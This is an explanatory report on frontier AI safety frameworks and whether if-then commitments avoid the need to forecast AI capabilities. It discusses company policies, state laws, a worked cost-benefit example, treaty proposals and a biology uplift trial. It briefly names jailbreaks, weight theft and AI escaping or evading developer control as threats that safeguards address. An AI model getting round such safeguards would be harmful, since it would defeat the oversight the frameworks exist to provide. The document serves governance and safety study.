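# Whether if-then AI safety commitments avoid the need to forecast AI capabilities

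## What if-then commitments are and who has made them

An if-then commitment is a rule that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a specified capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place. Until the safeguards are ready, the developer delays development or release. Since 2023, about a dozen AI companies have adopted policies based largely on such rules. These policies are usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. They cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Advocates hold that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on the rules. Whether an if-then commitment avoids the need for forecasts depends on the details of each part.

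### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the testing nonprofit METR develop the idea, explained it at length in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He credited the term "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper. His worked example is an AI model that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. Only a small percentage of people have the expertise to build a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would also want to. A model that could coach a novice through building one, looking at photographs and diagnosing mistakes as a human adviser would, might make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model.

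Under Karnofsky's rule for this case, roughly, if a model can walk a novice through building such a weapon, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting that help. The developer may also store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Until it can meet both conditions, the developer should neither release nor keep the model. Karnofsky also gives provisional numbers for the capability that triggers the rule. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and the model is dangerous if it gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The paper leaves open how much damage would count as catastrophic.

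The danger level in such a rule is the capability at which a model would cause unacceptable risk without the safeguard. The trigger is the test result or judgement that activates the "then" part. A developer can set the trigger below the danger level, and Karnofsky notes that some companies do this so that they act when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near. The gap between the trigger and the danger level is the warning margin.

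A safeguard is any measure that the "then" part requires, such as filters against misuse or protection against theft. The pause clause is the promise to delay if the safeguard is not ready. In Karnofsky's example, this clause would probably take effect early, because a developer that is not allowed even to store a dangerous model would have to stop developing it once warning signs appeared. Some commitments also have an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its promise if a competitor without similar rules is close to building more capable models.

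### How developers measure capability

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. In the weapons example, researchers would ideally give one group of novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and compare how many people in each group managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat window, observe where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.

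The most common method when Karnofsky wrote took even less effort. Evaluators asked the model chemistry and biology questions that were strictly easier to answer than advising a real weapon-builder would be. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to manage the harder task, but doing well doesn't show that it can. The test may also understate a model's ability, because the model might do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, or overstate it, because the model memorised similar questions. Karnofsky concludes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

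A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. This is why the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all combined limits on use with security for the weights. A company that published the weights of a dangerous model would give up most of its other safeguards.

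Debates about testing also rely on two measures of progress, effective compute and time horizon. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and effective compute adjusts that number for better methods. If a new technique gets the same result from half the operations, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute on the same hardware. A time horizon measures ability more directly. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

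### How companies adopted the idea

In 2023 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) worked with Karnofsky to define what they then called responsible scaling policies and to argue for them publicly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy, which Anthropic (2026) dates to 19 September 2023.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks" (OpenAI, 2023). The framework contained one of the earliest if-then commitments, which Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper reproduces. OpenAI promised to harden its security if a model reached the "high" risk level, or if the company forecast that one would.

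Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company defined "Critical Capability Levels" at which models may pose severe risks and listed possible safeguards, but it would choose among them case by case. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would either pause further work or add protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

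In the same month, sixteen companies made promises connected with an AI summit in Seoul. Each would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies gave themselves until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

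When Karnofsky's paper appeared that September, only three companies had relatively detailed frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that twelve companies had one by early 2026. Karnofsky had called the early frameworks experiments and prototypes, and warned that many of their tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

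### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Two of these frameworks arrange their commitments as ladders, and most public discussion uses their terms.

Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The number refers to a set of safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain, and a separate list of capability thresholds determines when a model needs them. ASL-2 covered the controls Anthropic already had in 2024. ASL-3 required strong measures against misuse and enough security that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. The main threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, with biological weapons as the first concern.

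In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse for ASL-3: access controls, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers in real time), slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Anthropic also set thresholds for AI research itself. In its March 2025 policy, it distinguished a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research work from one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

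Anthropic never clearly defined its standards for higher levels such as ASL-4. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the escalating tiers and the commitment to pause but kept the ASL-3 protections in force. Version 3.3, dated 26 May 2026, is the eighth version of the policy.

OpenAI's first framework rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only the high and critical levels. It applies them to three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

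| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
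| AI self-improvement | Has an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs security controls during development. For biology and cybersecurity, but not self-improvement, it also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so for all three capabilities the framework required it to halt further development until it had. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical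 level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already said, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

### What the law requires

In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments, though practice might be mature enough in about two years. Legislators have since required large developers to have and publish a framework, but they let the developers set the triggers.

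California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California SB 53 (2025) requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards based on its assessments, and reviews those safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

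SB 53 specifies the size and kind of harm that count as catastrophic, but it doesn't list capabilities that trigger a safeguard or prescribe a pause. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law leaves developers to work out how capable a model would have to be to cause such an incident, and to make any forecasts this requires.

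The words "comply with" still turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. Developers may not make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and violations carry civil penalties. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But they can rewrite their frameworks if they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

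A company's best-known policy may also differ from the one it writes to comply with the law. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A regulator therefore cannot necessarily enforce a trigger in a voluntary policy.

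New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to the Californian law. The two laws define catastrophic risk identically, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also refers to thresholds that the developer itself uses. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to implement the act. The department has broad power to make rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York could eventually require more detail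 than the statute does. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs agrees to write a safety and security framework, define tiers of risk and decide by stated criteria which risks it will accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly with the Code in mind, sets the company's own tiers for four threats named in the Code: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

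A draft US federal law would go further than any of these. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

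## The argument that people can agree without sharing a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI will reach a given capability. Someone who expects that within two years AI will coach novices through building weapons wants safeguards now, while someone who expects this in thirty years, or never, thinks money spent on those safeguards is wasted. Advocates of if-then commitments argue that both people can accept the same rule because it doesn't mention a date. For instance, a person can agree to Karnofsky's rule on weapons advice without having any view on whether it will apply next year.

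### The case for a compromise

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) contains an early version of the argument. It addressed both people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, and people who thought it was too early to worry and that developers had to build more advanced systems to understand the threats. METR argued that if developers made further scaling depend on test results, development should stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where the worries had been overblown. It added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

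Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that a commitment to pause under stated conditions could win much broader support than an immediate pause. Some of the people he wanted to persuade thought dangerous AI was far off. Others thought it might be near, but expected research on security and safety to keep up with it, or worried more about the United States losing its lead. He thought the most valuable step was to get people to agree that a pause might be needed at all, since they could revise the conditions later.

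Holden Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper calls the weapons rule a potentially "appealing compromise" between people who think the capability could emerge imminently and people who think it will take a very long time, if it ever comes. The first group can expect the rule to produce important safeguards soon, while the second can expect it to require little more than running tests.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that much of the preparation for an intelligence explosion would waste few resources if it proved unnecessary, and they include if-then commitments as an example. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over research, including research on AI, and technology advances far faster than before. They think one is more likely than not this century, but accept that it may never happen. Designing and running the tests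 for if-then commitments takes resources, but the commitments needn't otherwise slow AI development while their conditions are unmet.

They also see triggers as a way for people to agree that something serious is happening, which they may never do if each advance is modest. People could agree in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

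Governments often plan for risks in a way that depends much more on timelines than if-then commitments do. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method as "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the worst of them. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials judge less likely than one in 100,000 per year. Under that method, a dispute about timelines can determine whether anyone prepares for a risk. An if-then commitment keeps the risk on the list even if most people think it is remote.

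### A worked example

Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will reach a certain dangerous capability in the next few years, and B thinks the chance is 5 percent. They agree on everything else. If the capability arrives and nobody has built a safeguard, it will cause 100 units of harm. A safeguard costs 10 units and prevents all of that harm.

Compared with doing nothing, A expects to gain 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from building the safeguard now. B expects to gain 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so B refuses.

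Now suppose they agree to run tests, which cost 1, and to build the safeguard only if the tests find the capability. If the capability arrives, the safeguard saves a net 100 − 10 = 90. A expects to gain 0.6 × 90 − 1 = 53, and B expects to gain 0.05 × 90 − 1 = 3.5.

| Policy | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Build the safeguard now | +50 | −5 |
| Test, and build the safeguard if the capability appears | +53 | +3.5 |

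Both now prefer the conditional rule to either alternative. A also gains from waiting, because A sees a 40 percent chance that nobody will ever need the safeguard. Waiting saves A an average of 4, which is more than the tests cost. A expects the rule to cost 7 on average, while B expects it to cost 1.5.

By the same arithmetic, if someone thinks the probability is *p*, building now is worth 100*p* − 10 and the conditional rule is worth 90*p* − 1. The rule is better than doing nothing if *p* is above about 1 percent, and better than building now if *p* is below 90 percent, so everyone whose estimate falls between those limits prefers the rule. They still need to forecast whether the capability will arrive, but the forecast can be very rough.

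The upper limit could start to matter if forecasts converge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several independent methods now give earlier dates than before, and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic projections has narrowed, although reasonable experts still disagree. If nearly everyone came to think that the capability was more than 90 percent likely to arrive within the period, the parties in the example would do better to build the safeguard immediately.

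### What the example assumes

A and B disagree only about the probability. Real parties to a commitment may disagree about much more, and the rule may not work as intended.

A and B agree on how dangerous the capability is. If B thought it would cause harm of only 10, the safeguard would cost as much as it saved, and B would have no reason to pay for tests even if B shared A's timeline. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. They add that AI developers have published substantially different thresholds, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model crosses one.

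The example also assumes perfect tests. Real tests produce both misses and false alarms, and these errors affect A and B differently. A would rather build the safeguard now if the tests miss the capability more than about 6 percent of the time, while B would tolerate a miss rate of up to about 78 percent. B is less tolerant of false alarms than A. If the tests trigger the safeguard in more than about 37 percent of cases where the capability never arrives, B would rather have no rule. A would accept a false alarm rate of up to 75 percent before preferring to build now.

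A developer can reduce misses by setting the trigger further below the danger level, but this will usually cause more false alarms. A change that reassures A may therefore lose B's support. In 2023, METR said it wanted tests that gave reliable early warnings without constant false alarms, but that there was no assurance anyone could build them.

In the example, the safeguard is ready as soon as the tests show it is needed. Real safeguards take time to prepare, and whether a trigger leaves enough time depends partly on how fast capability grows. If the safeguard is late, the developer must pause, and the table leaves out the cost of that pause. METR thought that safeguards against the most extreme capabilities might need major advances in basic science, which could take a long and unpredictable time, and that a policy might require an indefinite pause until the safeguards were ready. Such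 a pause could cost B far more than the maximum of 11 it agreed to pay for tests and a safeguard.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started. The comparison fits the tests, which the parties pay for in advance, but it fits the safeguard less well. An if-then commitment postpones most of the spending until a test result triggers the safeguard, so it helps only if there is still time to act.

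A and B also worry about the same single threat. The people who write a real commitment have to name the capabilities that matter, and they may choose badly. Mengesha and colleagues recall that pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Karnofsky admits in his Carnegie Endowment paper that the most important risks from AI may be ones nobody has thought of yet, but he argues that a commitment can be useful without perfect foresight because many threats require the same safeguards. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, would help against several kinds of misuse.

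Finally, the example assumes that A and B will keep their promise. B's expected cost at signing is 1.5, but if the tests later find the capability, B must spend the full 10 immediately. A company may have even less reason to pay, because most of the harm would fall on other people. If a developer would suffer only 5 of the 100 in harm, spending 10 on the safeguard would leave it worse off, even though society would gain 90. The developer may therefore want to break a promise it made sincerely. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which had not yet triggered any pause.

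These weaknesses compound. If there is a 90 percent chance each that the tests detect the capability, that the developer can then build the safeguard in time, and that it keeps its promise, the rule works about 73 percent of the time. If the developer builds no safeguard in the other cases, the rule is worth about 38 to A and 2.3 to B. B still accepts it, but A would now much rather build the safeguard immediately, which is worth 50 and avoids all three problems.

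Someone who expects danger soon needs an if-then commitment to work almost every time, while a sceptic can accept an unreliable one. Karnofsky concedes part of this. He doubts that an if-then framework can be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

A might still sign, because 38 is better than nothing and B will never agree to build now. Karnofsky took roughly this position in 2023. He would have preferred a worldwide pause but didn't expect to build a large coalition for one. METR revised its page that October, after readers worried that people would take its support for these policies to mean they could replace regulation, or replace an immediate global pause if the world could achieve one. METR said it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation.

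### Six kinds of forecast

The claim that if-then commitments avoid forecasting is hard to assess because "forecast" can mean any of at least six predictions that could matter to the people who write or rely on a commitment.

| Forecast | Question | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | When will a model reach the danger level? | Not needed to state the rule |
| Rate of growth | How much will capability rise between tests? | Setting the test interval and the warning margin |
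| Size of jumps | How far above the trend could the next model be? | Setting the warning margin |
| Kind of threat | Which capabilities could lead to severe harm? | Writing the "if" |
| Feasibility of safeguards | Can developers build adequate protection, and how long will it take? | Writing the "then" |
| Future compliance | Will the parties pay the cost when the condition is met? | Deciding how far to rely on the rule |

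The compromise argument directly removes only the need to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive. Two people who both expect it in 2030 will still want different warning margins if one expects steady progress and the other expects a sudden leap from a single training run.

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on other questions. Suppose one person expects it in 2028 and another expects it in 2050, because the second thinks progress will soon stall for two decades. They can still agree on how much a model might improve in six months while progress lasts, and therefore on how often to test. They may also agree about the threats and the safeguards. This is an advantage because arguments about dates can otherwise stop people from discussing anything else.

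Mengesha and colleagues similarly conclude that if-then commitments "partially escape" the reliance on prediction, because thresholds chosen in advance settle who acts and how "without needing to predict when". Test results, rather than forecasts, then trigger the response. But they also argue that if governments adopt the same approach, they must know well before a model crosses a threshold who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. Someone has to decide how soon to start making those arrangements.

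### How advocates use timelines in planning

Advocates of if-then commitments have never proposed that companies stop forecasting. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky lists planning among the commitments' benefits. A company might predict that its models will have a dangerous capability in "N years" and use that to decide how many people to assign to security and preventing misuse. He notes that OpenAI's first framework discussed this sort of planning. Anthropic said several of its teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of completing the ASL-3 safeguards by the time it had ASL-3 models.

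A company's estimate of when a capability will arrive is a timeline, but it has a different role here than in an argument about whether to adopt safeguards at all. If the company expects the capability in five years and it arrives in two, the rule still applies, and the company has to wait until its safeguards are ready. If the capability takes ten years, the company has spent money on safeguards too early. As long as the company keeps its promise and the tests work, it loses time or money from a bad forecast, but the public isn't exposed to the danger.

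The argument is weakest in relying on companies to keep their promise to pause. A company that has planned badly faces a longer pause, so it has more reason to abandon the commitment. Forecasting when a capability will arrive therefore remains important in practice, even though the rule doesn't specify a date.

The case for adopting if-then commitments also depends on how soon extremely dangerous capabilities arrive. Karnofsky's example schedule allowed a year or two for voluntary trials before formal standards, outside audits and regulation. He warned that if such capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might help, but nobody should assume they would be developed well enough to contain those capabilities. Someone who expected the capabilities within two years would therefore have reason to doubt the plan, even if they accepted every rule in it.

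*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the same problem for AI policy in general. It recommends investments that are useful across many scenarios, such as safety and evaluation work that AI companies can expand as their models improve. But some of these companies' leaders have forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The paper acknowledges that many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right.

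### A conditional treaty between states

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) extends the idea from companies to governments by proposing a "conditional AI safety treaty". Countries would agree in advance to stop the development of any model that posed an unacceptable risk, and would let other development continue under supervision. A government that doubted the danger could sign without accepting an immediate halt to AI development, much as B accepts the rule in the example.

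The treaty would first set a threshold for training compute. Compute works as a filter because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and authorities can track the chips involved. Developers of models above the threshold would have to accept audits. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would evaluate each model at intervals during development for risks of misuse, malfunction and loss of control. If they found an unacceptable risk, the countries that signed would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private firms could check developers' security and management.

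The proposal covers civilian and military models, whether companies or governments build them. Authorities could check compliance by tracking chip sales through customs and financial records, looking for data centres from a distance, and inspecting sites. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

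Several of the difficult forecasts remain. Other researchers have proposed starting international oversight at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold will also go out of date as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. One proposal would have countries review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers want a review every couple of months. The right interval depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues would leave setting and revising the threshold to the safety institutes.

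The institutes may also be unsure whether a model is safe. Under the proposal, an institute should be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, but the UK institute said in 2024 that tests could not yet certify a model as safe. Developers could offer other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that risks are below an agreed level. If the institutes applied the standard strictly and found such arguments unconvincing, they might have to stop harmless models too, which a sceptical government would see as the false alarm problem on a much larger scale.

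A treaty could enforce compliance better than a company's policy, since governments can force a developer to pause, but governments may change their minds too. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources that follow from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to a 20 percent chance of getting it all. Once one of them had won, it would have no incentive to share. This favours signing early, while both sides are uncertain, but it also means a country might want to leave the treaty when it mattered most.

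Countries would also need to agree on when restrictions should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they could appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the rules only with its approval. The council might estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years, and compare it with the chance if the agreement stayed in place. The decision to end the agreement could then depend on a forecast, even if countries did not share one when they signed it.

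The political prospects are poor for now. In October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six major US technology companies.

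## Deciding how much capability is dangerous

Karnofsky's rule on weapons advice sets a danger level but no date. Under the rule, a model is dangerous if it gives a novice a substantial chance of producing a weapon, for instance more than 10 percent. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide why 10 percent is dangerous and 2 percent is not. That depends on how many people would misuse the model, what else they would need, and what would stop them. A danger level is therefore a conditional forecast of how much harm would follow if a developer released a model with this capability and no safeguard.

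### From capability to harm

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, explains how to choose danger levels, which he calls tripwires. In principle, a capability qualifies if the expected damage that safeguards would prevent outweighs their downsides, including the benefits lost when they delay or restrict the model. In practice, he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He and his collaborators roughly estimated the damage from each threat with and without safeguards. Nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of these threats. He expected judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance would always play a large role.

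The danger level depends heavily on conditions outside the model, such as how many people attempt attacks and how much damage an attack would cause. Suppose one person a year seriously attempts an attack with a biological weapon, and a successful attack causes $100 billion in damage. Suppose also that safeguards costing $1 billion a year would remove any advantage the model gives the attacker. The safeguards are worth their cost if, without them, the model would raise the attacker's chance of success by more than one percentage point.

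Suppose that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders well enough to stop nine attempts in ten, however much the attacker knows. The model would then have to raise the remaining attackers' chance of success by ten percentage points for the safeguards to be worthwhile. If ten people a year made an attempt instead of one, the required increase would fall back to one point. The model and its test results are the same in all three cases.

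Karnofsky writes that "no AI risk is only about AI", and that strict enough limits on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might keep the risk low even if a model could give expert advice. Defences may also improve after the first incidents. If criminals used a model for large-scale fraud, banks might invest in better detection, perhaps using similar models, before the losses became catastrophic. In cybersecurity, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Karnofsky thought defenders might gain at least as much as attackers, but that nobody could count on this, especially in the short run.

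Timelines can indirectly affect how much capability people consider dangerous. Someone who expects AI to be able to help novices make weapons next year will assess that ability against today's DNA screening, while someone who expects it in 2040 may imagine much better screening, or much cheaper laboratory equipment. Both could sign a rule about such help and still disagree about how much is too much.

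One way around this is to judge capabilities against a fixed state of the world. Karnofsky suggests preparing for capabilities that would cause major risks in the world as it is now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used a fixed baseline for its first weapons threshold, which covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

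Even so, Anthropic had to make a prediction to justify the threshold. It argued that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It also admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would concern it. It set no threshold for cyber operations. One reason was that by the time models had the capability, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders were using similar capabilities.

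### Testing what a novice can do

In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, novices try to make a weapon with or without the model's help. This would show whether people with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they do better than the control group. Both results matter, because the model would add little to the danger if most of the control group also succeeded, and the danger would still be small if the model tripled a one-in-a-million chance of success.

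Since nobody can run this experiment, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For this threat, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Success would not prove that the model was dangerous, because a controlled test differs from the real world, but it would leave no practical test that could show the model was safe. Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

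Written questions about biology can clear a weak model with little effort, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge would presumably fail the limit eval too. Companies had used the fact that models scored below experts on such tests to help rule out danger. By early 2025 the tests could no longer do this on their own for most new models, because models had overtaken the experts. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article for METR (2026) by a researcher who later helped run a laboratory trial.

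### The rule-out standard

Anthropic's policy already addressed this situation with a rule-out standard. Under this standard, a developer activates safeguards when it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required Anthropic to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a threshold. The company had to map the most likely and consequential threats and argue that it hadn't missed any that posed a substantial risk. It needed strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Because an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, Anthropic had to test versions without safety training and show that people with realistic resources couldn't get useful results. It also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and better techniques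 before the next full round of tests. If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. In a footnote, the company warned that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even while its models were "not demonstrably close" to the threshold.

Later that month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out that one of its models could guide a novice through building a weapon, though it had not established that any could.

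The standard reduces the need to predict harm. In the earlier example, the capability would cause 100 units of harm and the safeguard would cost 10, so a developer should build the safeguard if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that its model has the capability. It doesn't need to know whether the chance is 20 percent or 90 percent, and people who disagree about that can support the same decision as long as all their estimates are above 10 percent. The estimate of harm can also be rough. If the true figure were 500, the cutoff would fall to 2 percent and the developer should still build the safeguard.

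This works best when the safeguard is a small burden. If the burden were 60 instead of 10, the developer would need to be more than 60 percent confident that the capability was present, so estimates of 20 and 90 percent would lead to different decisions. Anthropic says its ASL-3 safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations. A long pause would be a far greater burden, so a probability high enough to justify filters may not justify a pause.

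The standard also requires some forecasting. Someone still has to decide which capability the developer must rule out. The developer also has to allow for outsiders finding better ways to use the model after its release, and Anthropic described estimating these effects as "very difficult given the state of research today". The policy did not give a probability at which Anthropic would consider a risk ruled out. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the company could exclude the risk to its own satisfaction.

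When a developer activates safeguards also depends on how hard its tests are. A company with only easy tests will soon be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities, while one that has invested in difficult laboratory studies might rule them out for the same model and activate safeguards a year later. Early activation can therefore result from easy tests as much as from a dangerous model.

### The wet-lab trial

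A month after the activation, a trial began that was closer to Karnofsky's ideal experiment than any earlier public study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

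For eight weeks, participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease. The only instructions they received were safety training and a short statement of each task's goal. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

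The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that the models would more than double this number. The subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) in a companion survey expected the same.

| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
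|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

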